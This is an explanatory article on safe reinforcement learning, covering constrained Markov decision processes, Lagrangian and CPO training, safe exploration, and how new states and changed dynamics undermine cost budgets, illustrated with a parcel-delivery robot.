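# Safe reinforcement learning when the deployed agent meets states it never trained on

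## Writing a safety requirement as a constrained decision problem

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and changes its behaviour to raise the score. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field concerned with the harm such a program can do, both during and after training. Researchers work on it for uses such as robots, self-driving cars and medical treatment. Their most common approach is to measure harm with a second number and look for the highest-scoring behaviour that keeps average harm under a limit. Training can establish that harm stays under the limit only for the situations it included, and a deployed machine eventually meets others, such as an object that was not in the simulator or a corridor with a new layout. How much protection the limit gives in those situations depends on exactly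 what it states.

### The basic terms

Consider a robot that delivers parcels inside a large building. The program that controls it is the *agent*. The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed and the locations of walls, people and wet patches. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) point out in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a robot often has no direct access to the state and has to infer it from its sensor readings, which are its *observations*.

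An *action* is one thing the agent can do at one step, such as a steering command. The *transition dynamics* specify the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, they include the fact that the same braking command leads to a longer slide on a wet patch than on a dry one. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that is high when the task goes well. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action.

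An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, here one delivery, and the *initial-state distribution* gives the probability of an episode starting in each state. At each step, the policy chooses an action, the robot receives a reward, and the dynamics determine the next state, until the parcel arrives or time runs out. The sum of the rewards is the *return*. Together these parts make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over very many episodes.

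A *constrained* Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds two things. One is a *cost*, a number that the designer charges for unsafe events and keeps separate from the reward. The other is a *budget*, written d, which is the most expected cost the designer allows. With r for reward, c for cost, and s and a for the state and action at step t, the problem is to

maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

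The E stands for an average over where the episode starts, which actions the policy happens to pick, and how the world responds. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. The field cites Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for this formalism. Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while keeping throughput high. Researchers later applied the formalism to safety. By convention, a policy counts as safe if its expected cost is below the threshold (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*). This sense of "safe" is narrower than the everyday one, since a policy that injures someone on one trip in two thousand is safe under a budget of one injury per thousand trips.

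### A robot with two routes

Suppose the delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route brings a return of 6, but with probability 0.1 the robot drives into a puddle, at a cost of 1. The long route brings a return of 2 and is dry. The budget is 0.05 per trip.

Always taking the short route has an expected cost of 0.1, twice the budget. Always taking the long route has an expected cost of 0 and an expected return of 2. The robot can also mix them by taking the short route with probability q. Its expected return is then 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q, and its expected cost is 0.1q. The return rises with q, so the best policy uses the largest q that the budget allows. Setting 0.1q = 0.05 gives q = 0.5. The robot therefore tosses a fair coin before each trip, and its expected return is 4, twice that of always taking the long route.

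The standard way of solving such problems when the answer is less obvious is to turn the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* is the return minus a price λ for each unit of expected cost above the budget:

L(q, λ) = 2 + 4q − λ(0.1q − 0.05).

λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. The short route is worth 6 − 0.1λ and the long route 2. At λ = 30 the short route is worth 3, so a robot that maximises L always takes it and exceeds the budget. At λ = 50 the short route is worth 1, so the robot always takes the long route and uses none of the budget. Only at λ = 40 are the routes worth the same, so only there can a policy that uses exactly 0.05 also maximise L. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) describes how an algorithm finds such a value. The algorithm raises the multiplier while the policy exceeds the budget, lowers it while the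 policy stays under, and never lets it fall below zero.

The multiplier of 40 is the rate at which the return rises with the budget. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.06 allows q to rise from 0.5 to 0.6, which adds 0.4 to the return, or 40 times 0.01. The multiplier is also the return given up for each puddle avoided, since moving ten trips from the short route to the long one prevents one puddle on average and lowers the return of each trip by 4. If the budget were 0.1 or more, the robot could always take the short route, so extra budget would not increase the return and the multiplier would be zero.

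The coin toss means the robot knowingly takes the riskier route on some mornings when a dry one is open, which is allowed because the constraint limits only an average. Without randomness the robot has two policies, one over budget and one well under it, and mixing them makes the best use of the budget. In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one of the best policies uses no randomness; Roy and colleagues note that this is not true in general of a CMDP. But the amount of randomness needed is small. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves, for limits on long-run averages in finite problems of a standard type, that with K constraints it is never necessary to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) shows that for discounted sums, in which later rewards and costs count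 for less, some best policy under M constraints uses at most M actions more than a policy without randomness would. With one budget, the robot therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. The 1989 paper also shows that with a single constraint a round-robin policy does as well over the long run, so the robot could alternate its routes instead of tossing a coin.

Larger problems have the same structure. Expected return and expected cost depend on the policy only through how often it visits each state-action pair, and both are linear in those frequencies, as they are linear in q here. Finding the best frequencies is therefore a linear programme. The Lagrangian approach leads to a companion programme, called the dual, which Altman (1998) obtained for problems with a total expected cost.

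### Why the cost stays out of the reward

A simpler design would subtract a fixed penalty for each puddle from the reward and train the robot in the ordinary way, but the designer would have to guess the number 40 in advance. That number depends on how often the robot hits puddles and how much time the short route saves, which training is supposed to find out. With a penalty of 39, the robot hits twice as many puddles as the budget allows, and with 41 it never uses the short route. Even at exactly 40, the routes tie, and nothing in the reward favours a half-and-half mixture over any other.

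In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei also argue more generally that nobody can compute the right penalty from the safety requirement and check it before training starts. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may keep the agent from learning anything. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the harm further no longer makes the system usefully safer. Unlike a penalty, a budget can state that point directly. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. In the constrained version, people choose the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts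 the fine until the car meets it.

Roy and colleagues measured how much harder it becomes to guess penalty weights when there is more than one requirement. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced agents that met it, and many of them also did the task well. Adding the lava requirement made 49 combinations, of which two produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations succeeded. The grid was coarse, and they acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search method would help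 to some degree, but 343 training runs are too many for an engineer working with a real robot.

*ROSARL* (2023) objects to separating cost from reward, because a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function, leaving the designer with two difficult signals instead of one. It proposes keeping a single reward and calculating the penalty for unsafe states from properties of the environment, which the agent estimates as it learns. The idea has some merit for a requirement with zero tolerance. In the delivery example, every penalty above 40 has the same effect as banning the short route, so nobody needs the exact figure. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines, for control problems in general, how large a penalty must be for the penalised problem and the strictly constrained one to have the same solutions. With a tolerance of 0.05, however, no fixed penalty singles out the best policy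 that stays within the limit.

Ray and colleagues also address a deeper version of the objection. If the designer writes the cost function badly, the agent will be unsafe while satisfying its constraint, and the problem of specifying what people want has only moved from the reward function to the cost function. They answer, partly by conjecture, that people can teach a cost function by example just as they can teach a reward function, and that "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. That seems plausible for requirements this broad, but it is less reassuring when the harm depends on an object that the cost function leaves out.

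### Averages, probabilities and absolute rules

A budget on expected cost limits the average over episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that every run stays within the limit. Depending on the task, single runs can stray far from the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) works through a small problem in which each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and moving right ends the episode. If damage must never exceed five, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so damage is always five. The best stationary policy when damage only has to average five is to go left with probability 5/6 at every step. Under that policy, one episode in six ends with no damage, and about 13% end with more than ten units.

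Some requirements can tolerate that spread, but others can't. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. If the battery runs out on a cold day, the driver is stranded even if average consumption was within the battery's capacity.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write the constraint. Some limit an expected total, as above. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any time during the episode. An *almost-sure* constraint must hold with probability one, either for the episode's total or at every step. Its threshold can change from step to step, as a speed limit changes along a road.

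In the delivery example the first two are the same, because the robot hits at most one puddle per trip and each hit costs 1. They differ when harms come in clusters. Suppose the short route has three puddles in a row, and a robot that slides into the first always slides through all three. The probability of hitting any puddle is still 0.1, but the expected number of hits is 0.3.

| Requirement | Largest share of short trips | Expected return |
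|---|---|---|
| Expected puddles per trip at most 0.05 | 1/6 | 2.67 |
| Probability of any puddle at most 0.05 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Never a puddle | 0 | 2 |

The first row is stricter than the second whenever each violation has a cost of at least 1 and costs are not discounted, because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues describe chance constraints as quite challenging to solve directly, and report that researchers use this inequality to replace them with a limit on an expected total. To keep the probability of ever being unsafe below δ in an episode of T + 1 steps, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, that total is the expected number of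 unsafe steps minus δ, so the probability limit follows. A policy can meet the probability limit and still fail this test, as the robot with the three puddles does at q = 1/2.

The last row of the table is the natural choice for a *catastrophe*, an unsafe event whose harm cannot be undone. Averaging lets uneventful trips offset an accident, which makes little sense when the accident is a death or a destroyed machine. But an absolute rule can be met only if at least one policy has no risk at all. In this example, taking the dry route is such a policy. A robot that moves among people may have none, in which case no policy satisfies the rule and the designer must again decide how small a probability is small enough.

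Anyone judging a finished agent must also estimate its expected cost from a finite number of runs, because computing it exactly would take infinitely many, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes. For the robot with a true rate of one puddle in twenty trips, a test of 100 trips has a standard error of about 0.022, nearly half the budget. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes about 1,900 trips. A paper's safety theorem may also include a "high probability" that does not measure how likely a single trip is to go wrong. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it is the probability, over the randomness of the learning process, that the expected-cost limit holds for every policy the agent tries.

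### What the designer has to choose

The mathematics starts once someone has decided which events count, what each costs, and how large the budget is.

The list of events that incur a cost is the easiest part of the constraint to get wrong without noticing. In one standard configuration of Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that Ray and colleagues built for testing safe reinforcement learning, the scene contains a fragile vase, but the agent incurs no cost for hitting it. An agent could knock the vase over in every episode and still finish with zero recorded cost. The cost figures can't reveal this kind of omission because they are computed from the same list. Somebody has to watch recordings of the episodes or count breakages separately from the cost signal to find it.

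The designer must also decide how much cost to assign to each unsafe event. By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, and in their experiments Ray and colleagues combined all the dangers of a scene into one such signal. Touching a vase and running into a moving object then have the same cost, and a policy that maximises return will use its budget on whichever harm saves the most time. The symptom is an average cost well within budget that comes mostly from the worst kind of event. Separate costs with separate budgets prevent this, and the environments report each kind of cost separately. Because costs are assigned per step, standing in a puddle for twenty steps adds 20 to the total, while one hard impact adds 1. If the designer also discounts costs by 1% per step, a collision 200 steps into the trip adds only about 0.13. Roy and colleagues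 also note that penalties can teach an agent to end the episode as early as possible, which shows up as short episodes with little cost and little return.

Roy and colleagues observe that intuition is a poor guide to setting the budget, and cite experimenters who first trained an agent with no constraint to see the typical range of costs and then picked a limit. This is convenient for comparing algorithms, but the limit for a real machine should depend on how much harm people will accept, not on how badly an unconstrained agent behaves. Roy and colleagues suggest using only costs of 0 or 1 and averaging them per step, so that the budget is easy to read as a share of time between 0 and 1. The unit still matters, because a limit that sounds strict can allow many violations. Staying off lava 99% of the time allows ten steps in the lava in an episode of 1,000 steps. A budget of 0.05 puddles per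 trip, at 200 trips a day, allows ten puddles a day.

The multiplier helps identify a badly chosen budget. If it settles at zero, the limit isn't affecting the policy. With a budget of 0.2, for example, the delivery robot would take the short route every time and stay well below the limit. If the multiplier keeps climbing, there may be no policy that meets the limit. This would happen if the long route also had a puddle and the robot hit it on 6% of trips.

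Suppose the designer has done all this well, and the robot has passed its tests. It takes the short route on half its trips, and its average cost over thousands of deliveries is 0.05. One morning a builder leaves a glass panel standing across the short route, and the robot's random choice sends it that way. The floor, the motors and the physics of collisions haven't changed, but training contained no glass. The robot is therefore in a *new state*, one that training never or almost never reached. Ibarz and colleagues wrote that the laboratory robots of their time that learned single skills from camera images could generally handle only the specific objects they had trained on. The figures above don't account for the panel either. The probability of 0.1 describes puddles on a clear corridor, the initial-state distribution gave no weight to a morning like this, and nobody assigned a cost to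 breaking a panel. Having met the budget of 0.05 so far doesn't guarantee that the robot will meet it with the panel there.

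## Training to meet the constraint, and why the set of states is taken as fixed

What the training procedure measured determines how far the delivery robot's record of 0.05 puddles per trip applies to a corridor with a glass panel. Some procedures adjust the penalty for harm until the average harm meets the limit. Some restrict how much the policy can change at each update, and others start with behaviour known to be safe and extend it gradually. All of them rely on a set of states fixed before training, but they use it at different points in their calculations.

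### Adjusting the price of harm

Lagrangian training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier λ. While λ stays still, the algorithm improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on a modified reward. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that reward as r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d). Here γ, a number just below 1, is the discount factor, and (1 − γ)d spreads the budget d over the steps of the task. The algorithm then averages the cost of the new policy and moves the multiplier:

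λ ← max(0, λ + α(average cost − d)).

The learning rate α sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the delivery robot starts with λ = 10 and α = 400, and each policy update runs until the robot has found the best policy for the current λ. The long route is always worth 2.

| Round | λ | Worth of short route | Route chosen | Expected cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | short | 0.1 | 30 |
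| 2 | 30 | 3 | short | 0.1 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 1 | long | 0 | 30 |

The robot then repeats rounds 2 and 3 indefinitely. Whenever training stops, the latest policy either has twice the permitted cost or leaves the budget unused. But over one cycle the robot takes the short route half the time and λ averages 40, which is the correct solution. For this reason, the general algorithm of Chemingui and colleagues returns the average of all the policies it produced. They prove convergence for that average, assuming that at least one policy stays strictly below the budget, as the long route does here.

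With neural networks, each round usually changes the policy only a little, so the mixture of routes swings around the right value instead of jumping. But Chemingui and colleagues say that Lagrangian methods that learn from recorded data are unstable in practice. Some runs oscillate or diverge, and others end with policies so cautious that they earn almost no reward.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) makes a more basic criticism, that convergence guarantees nothing about the policies an agent runs before it converges. In the table, two of the first three policies exceed the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem in a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. The robot roughly met its limit until about iteration 350,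 when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could follow. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit, but could substantially reduce its return.

The assumption of a fixed set of states comes in when the algorithm computes the average cost. It uses only the episodes the policy ran, so a state that no episode visited adds nothing to the average. A neural network will still output an action when the robot's camera shows a glass panel, but training has never corrected that action. A rare appearance in training would have made little difference. If a panel had stood in the corridor on one trip in 5,000, and breaking it cost 1, it could have added at most 0.0002 to the expected cost, or 1/250 of the budget.

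Chemingui and colleagues work with a fixed set of recorded experience, where the gap is easier to see. They treat states missing from the records as a separate problem from meeting the cost limit, and note that the learner's error depends on how well the records cover what the best policy would do.

### Limiting each policy update

A Lagrangian algorithm finds out what a new policy costs by running it. Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in the same 2017 paper, tries to predict the cost beforehand. Write π for the current policy, π′ for the proposed one, and J for expected discounted cost. They prove that

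J(π′) − J(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A(s, a) + 2γε/(1 − γ) · D(s) ].

E is the average over states that the *current* policy visits, with actions drawn from the proposed policy. The *cost advantage* A(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s and then returning to the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The factor 1/(1 − γ) converts the average per step into a total over time.

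For a single choice between two routes, the average of A exactly equals the change in expected cost. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route on 30% of trips, so its expected cost is 0.03. The short route costs 0.07 more than that, and the long route 0.03 less. If the robot instead takes the short route on 50% of trips, the average cost advantage is 0.5 × 0.07 − 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.02, and the expected cost rises by the same amount, from 0.03 to 0.05.

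In a longer task, the proposed policy takes the robot to different states, so an average over the old ones is only approximate. The remaining term allows for the error. D(s) measures how differently the two policies act in state s. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, so it is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they have no action in common. To get ε, we average the cost advantage of the proposed policy's actions in each state, then take the largest absolute value of these averages over all states.

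An algorithm that obeyed the whole inequality would never exceed the budget, provided it started within it. Achiam and colleagues point out that its steps might be very small, because the allowance grows steeply as γ approaches 1. CPO therefore keeps only the cost-advantage term and separately caps the average difference between the old and new policies at a number δ, measured by a statistical distance called the KL divergence. The guarantee becomes weaker. After an update, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to

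√(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,400ε. If each step has a cost of at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total cost above 100, so the bound rules nothing out once ε exceeds about 0.07. This happens if the new policy's choices add an average of 0.1 unsafe steps in even one state.

In each round, CPO runs the current policy and estimates how small changes to the network would affect return, cost and the distance from the old policy. It then solves for the best change within the limits on cost and distance. Unlike Lagrangian training, it calculates the multiplier from scratch in each round. The estimates contain errors, so CPO shrinks the step until the measured limits hold. If the policy is already over budget and no permitted step would bring it back, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. Achiam and colleagues also tried adding a safety margin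 to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the robot was about to enter an unsafe state. The margin made up for almost all of the remaining error.

In their simulations, CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian method repeatedly overshot or undershot. Two years later, Ray and colleagues got the opposite result on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym. They scaled the results so that an ordinary unconstrained algorithm scored 1 for return and 1 for excess cost (cost above the limit). At the end of training, CPO scored 0.59 for excess cost, compared with 0.03 and 0.02 for two Lagrangian methods. But the Lagrangian agents gave up most of their return to achieve this, scoring 0.24 and 0.33, compared with 0.78 for CPO. Ray and colleagues called CPO's poor result surprising. One possible reason is that Safety Gym rearranges the scene in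 every episode, which makes the estimates used for each policy update noisier.

These results help explain why two papers from 2026 classify CPO differently. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* credits it with a worst-case bound on constraint violations even during training, while *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists it among algorithms that ensure safety only at convergence. The bound can be very loose, and it holds for an exact update that the practical algorithm only approximates.

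CPO depends on the fixed set of states in two places. The first is an average over only the states that the current policy visits, as in Lagrangian training. The second is the worst case ε, a maximum over every state in the set named in the problem statement, which the proof takes to be finite. This maximum covers states that the robot has never reached, but only if they are in the set. CPO never computes ε, because the maximum over unvisited states cannot be determined from samples of visited ones. Even if the designer had included the glass panel and knew ε exactly, J would still average over starting conditions that gave no weight to mornings with a panel.

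### Growing a set of safe policies

Both approaches let the robot discover dangers partly by running into them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when the robot learns in a real building. Safe exploration methods start from a policy that the designer already knows is safe, and try another only when everything learned so far implies that it is safe too.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a recent example from researchers at ETH Zurich, the designer supplies a rough model of the transition dynamics and a limit B on how much the true dynamics may differ from it. B restricts both the size of the difference and how abruptly it may vary between similar states and actions. The designer must also know that at least one policy stays below the budget by some margin under every version of the dynamics that the rough model allows. The paper calls safe exploration generally ill-posed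 without such prior knowledge, because nobody could certify any policy as safe.

The method describes the dynamics with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every input. The margin widens with distance from the recorded data.

1. Draw many candidate versions of the dynamics at random, enough to make it very likely that at least one is close to the truth everywhere.
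2. Trim each candidate to the range that the data so far allow.
3. Keep only the policies whose expected cost is within the budget, less a small margin, under *every* candidate. The margin covers the remaining gap between the closest candidate and the truth.
4. Among these policies, choose the one with the highest predicted return that will also pass through enough uncertain states and actions to teach the model something.
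5. Run that policy for one episode, add the data, and return to step 2. Stop when no permitted policy would meet enough uncertainty.

For the delivery robot, suppose the margin is 0.01, which leaves a working budget of 0.04. The long route is known to be dry. Before the robot has tried the short route, its candidates for the probability of a puddle there go as high as 0.4. A policy that takes the short route with probability q is safe under the worst candidate only if 0.4q ≤ 0.04, so the robot may take it on up to 10% of trips. As data from those trips rules out the higher candidates, the limit rises. It is 20% once the worst remaining candidate is 0.2, and 40% once it is 0.1, which is still below the ideal 50% because of the margin.

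The method's high-probability guarantee on expected cost covers every episode from the first. The paper also proves that learning stops after finitely many episodes with a policy close to the best one *reachable* from the starting policies. A policy is reachable if gradual changes lead to it while expected cost stays strictly below the budget. Suppose a robot can cross a ramp safely at low speed or at high speed, but slides back at speeds in between. If it starts slow, it may never find the fast crossing, even if that would be better.

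In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart, the method kept within the budget in every episode, while a version that relied on the average model exceeded it. The researchers also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car driving around a stack of tyres. They first recorded 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes, and repeated the experiment three times. The car improved on the starting policy and stayed within its budget for collision damage.

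These experiments are better evidence for the approach than for the theorem. For a system with four state coordinates, if B were 3, the paper's formula would require at least 200 million candidates to reach 95% confidence that one is close enough, but the simulations used 30. Their main results also relied on a faster way of drawing candidates that the theory does not cover, and the race car used five neural networks, a version the paper describes as a heuristic to which the theorems do not apply.

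Smoothness lets this method draw conclusions about states the robot has never visited, but only within a fixed set of states, because someone must first choose the quantities that make up a state. If these are the robot's position and speed, then its state is the same whether or not a glass panel blocks the corridor. The model has plenty of data for that state, so it predicts with a narrow margin of error that the robot will pass through.

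A state that included a measurement of the object ahead would work better. An unfamiliar reading would widen the margin of error, and the robot would keep away if some of the resulting candidates led to a cost. This would still require a cost function that penalizes breaking the panel, and a value of B that holds near the panel. Collisions make B hard to choose because the robot's motion changes abruptly between a millimetre from the glass, where it rolls freely, and the surface, where it stops.

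### When the constraint holds

| Method | Promise about expected cost | Result in experiments | Where the fixed states enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | Within budget at convergence | Close to budget at the end in Safety Gym, with spikes during training elsewhere | Average over visited states |
| CPO | Approximately within budget after each update | Close to budget in its first tests, well over it in Safety Gym | Average over visited states, and a worst case over a named set |
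| Sampling-based safe exploration | Within budget in every episode, with high probability | Within budget on the pendulum, cart and race car | Smoothness between states with chosen coordinates |

If all training happens in a simulator, a guarantee about convergence may be enough, since violations during training hurt nobody. Lagrangian training is then a sensible first choice because it is simple and did best at meeting the limit in Safety Gym, although the designer should check how much of the task the agent still performs. When the robot learns on real hardware, the stronger guarantee, which also covers training, is worth the extra effort if the designer has a safe starting policy and enough data to calibrate the model.

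Ray and colleagues recommend comparing methods' harm during training by their *cost rate*, the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. This rate times the average episode length can be compared with the budget to see whether the average training episode stayed within it. They acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one, so the learning curve is worth inspecting too.

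### Why researchers keep the set fixed

Without some restriction on the states a robot may meet, no training method could guarantee safety. Suppose two buildings are identical throughout training, and afterwards a transparent sheet appears in the only corridor of each. In one building the sheet is a plastic curtain that the robot should push through to deliver urgent medicine, and in the other it is glass, where the robot should stop. Training has given the robot the same policy for both buildings, so if its sensors cannot tell the sheets apart, that policy will be wrong in at least one. A theorem that guarantees safety has to exclude such pairs, either by specifying the possible states or by assuming some connection between new states and those seen in training.

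Fixing the set of states also makes experiments easier to compare. Ray and colleagues complained in 2019 that different papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it difficult to identify the most promising methods. A fair comparison requires running both algorithms on the same task many times. If each laboratory added its own unfamiliar states, one algorithm might appear safer only because the states it met were easier to handle.

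Safety Gym, built by Ray and colleagues, combines three simulated robots with three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the right button, and pushing a box. Each combination has two levels with safety constraints and one without. The simulator places the objects at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a path. The researchers wanted agents to generalise, and they named robustness to *distribution shift* (any difference between training and deployment conditions) as a key safety issue.

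The benchmark has five main kinds of hazard: dangerous areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. It does not split its layouts into training and test sets, although its tools allow users to do so. An agent trained on vases and pillars therefore meets vases and pillars again during evaluation, only in new positions.

The sensors depend on the same list. Safety Gym's robots detect objects with simulated lidar, a sensor that measures how near things are in each direction, and each lidar responds to only one kind of object. If someone placed a glass panel in the scene without adding a lidar for glass, the panel wouldn't change the robot's lidar readings.

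In 2023, *Safety Gymnasium* presented a larger suite with 16 algorithms, tasks for several agents at once, and tasks that use only camera images. Its navigation tasks, as currently documented, keep the earlier design. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the easier constrained level has eight hazard areas and one vase, and the harder level has ten of each. Positions and rotations are random. At both levels the agent receives 48 lidar readings, 16 each for the goal, the hazard areas and the vases. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* page, the hazard areas likewise increase from four to eight and the gremlins from four to six. The harder levels of both tasks add more objects but no new kinds of object.

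This list is a default that users can change. According to an older project page for Safety-Gymnasium, they can define their own objects and build a custom environment in about 100 lines of code. Camera images also remove the need for a separate lidar for each object, since a new object changes the image. Researchers can find out whether the agent then responds sensibly only by testing it with unfamiliar objects.

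Treating the set of states as fixed is reasonable when the designer controls the surroundings. In a fenced factory cell, an engineer can list the parts, tools and positions that a robot arm will encounter, and staff can keep everything else out. Ray and colleagues link constraints to standard safety engineering, where people identify hazards and keep the system away from them. An agent can also learn general lessons from a fixed set of states. A robot that avoids vases in thousands of random layouts has learned something about vases that should hold in the next layout.

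The delivery robot's designer has much less control, because visitors, builders and cleaners decide what stands in the corridor. The designer could add glass panels to the simulator, but next week the obstacle may be a ladder or a dog. The training figures don't show that obstacles are missing from the simulator. The multiplier averages 40, CPO's cost estimates pass their check, and the Gaussian process's margin of error is narrow, whether or not a builder will soon carry a sheet of glass into the corridor.

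## Telling new states from changed dynamics

The short route can become more dangerous for the delivery robot in two ways. A builder may leave a glass panel standing across it, which puts the robot in a new state. Or the robot's tyres may wear smooth, so that it slides into the puddle twice as often. This is a case of *changed dynamics*, where the same action in the same familiar state now leads to different outcomes. Either change can push the expected cost over the budget of 0.05. Worn tyres make the robot's old data wrong, and fresh data from the same corridor will correct them. The old data are still right after the panel appears, but they include no states with glass.

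### Two ways to exceed the same budget

Suppose the panel stands on the short route on 5% of trips, in front of the puddle. It is already there when the trip begins, but the robot can't see it from its starting point, so it tosses its coin as usual and takes the short route half the time. When it reaches the panel, it either breaks it, with probability h and at a cost of 1, or stops and gives up the delivery. In both cases it never gets as far as the puddle. The expected cost per trip is then

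0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5 × h = 0.0475 + 0.025h.

The cost is 0.0475 if the robot always stops in time and 0.0725 if it never does. The robot exceeds its budget when h is above 0.1, and training gives no information about h because the robot never came near glass.

The robot's own records would look slightly better than before. Nobody assigned a cost to breaking glass, so the recorded cost is 0.0475 for any value of h. The improvement is hard to notice because the standard error shrinks to the size of the difference only after about 7,600 trips.

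Worn tyres are much easier to detect. If the probability of sliding into the puddle on the short route rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected cost at q = 0.5 is 0.10. At 200 trips a day, the robot takes the short route about 100 times and slides about 20 times, more than three standard deviations above the 10 slides expected from its training record. The designer can then solve the same problem with the new probability. Setting 0.2q = 0.05 gives q = 0.25, and the expected return falls from 4 to 3. The multiplier at which the two routes tie falls from 40 to 20, because it now takes half as many detours to avoid one slide.

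### Which part of a step has changed

A systematic way to sort such changes comes from Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They take a single step of interaction and write the probability of everything that happens in it as a product of five factors:

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

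These factors are, in order, the probabilities of the state s, the observation o that the agent receives there, the action a, the next state s′, and the reward r. The first factor is a separate source of change only at the start of an episode, because every later state comes from the transition dynamics. Ordinary learning changes the action factor all the time, but Wibowo and colleagues don't count that as a shift. For this factor, they count only changes in how the machine carries out its policy, such as rounding the network's numbers to fit a cheaper chip, and call these changes in *policy implementation*.

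They define a distribution shift as a difference between two of these joint distributions for the same policy parameters, so at least one of the five mechanisms must have changed. They also record whether the change happens between training and deployment, during operation, or both. The table below applies this scheme to the delivery robot, and its last column adds how each change relates to what the robot has already experienced.

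| Change | Factor | What the robot meets |
|---|---|---|
| A glass panel is in the corridor when the trip begins | Initial state | A new state |
| More trips begin with a wet floor | Initial state | Familiar states in different proportions |
| A builder sets the panel down during the trip | Transition dynamics | A new state |
| The tyres wear smooth | Transition dynamics | Changed dynamics |
| A technician remounts the camera | Observation | Familiar states that look different |
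| A cheaper chip rounds the network's numbers | Policy implementation | Familiar states, slightly different actions |
| The operator pays more for fast deliveries | Reward | Familiar states, a different goal |

The last two columns don't match. Wibowo and colleagues treat a layout that stays fixed through the episode as part of the initial state, and changes during the episode as part of the dynamics. The category of the same glass panel therefore depends on whether the builder installs it before or after the robot sets off. This distinction makes sense for deciding which part of a simulator to modify, but it matters little for protecting the glass, because in both cases the robot rolls and brakes as it always did and has no experience of panels.

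The product also has a factor for reward but none for cost, so a designer who works with a CMDP needs a sixth factor, p(c | s, a, s′). This factor would change if the building's owner began to charge for scuffed walls.

An earlier scheme treats the set of states as a separate category. *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) sorts hazards by the elements of the decision process: the set of states, the set of actions, the transition probabilities, the rewards and the starting distribution. In its example, a driverless warehouse vehicle faces hazards absent from its training, including workers and other robots that interact with it, a changed layout, an unusual starting position, malfunctions and noisy sensors. The paper traces each hazard to one element, or at most two.

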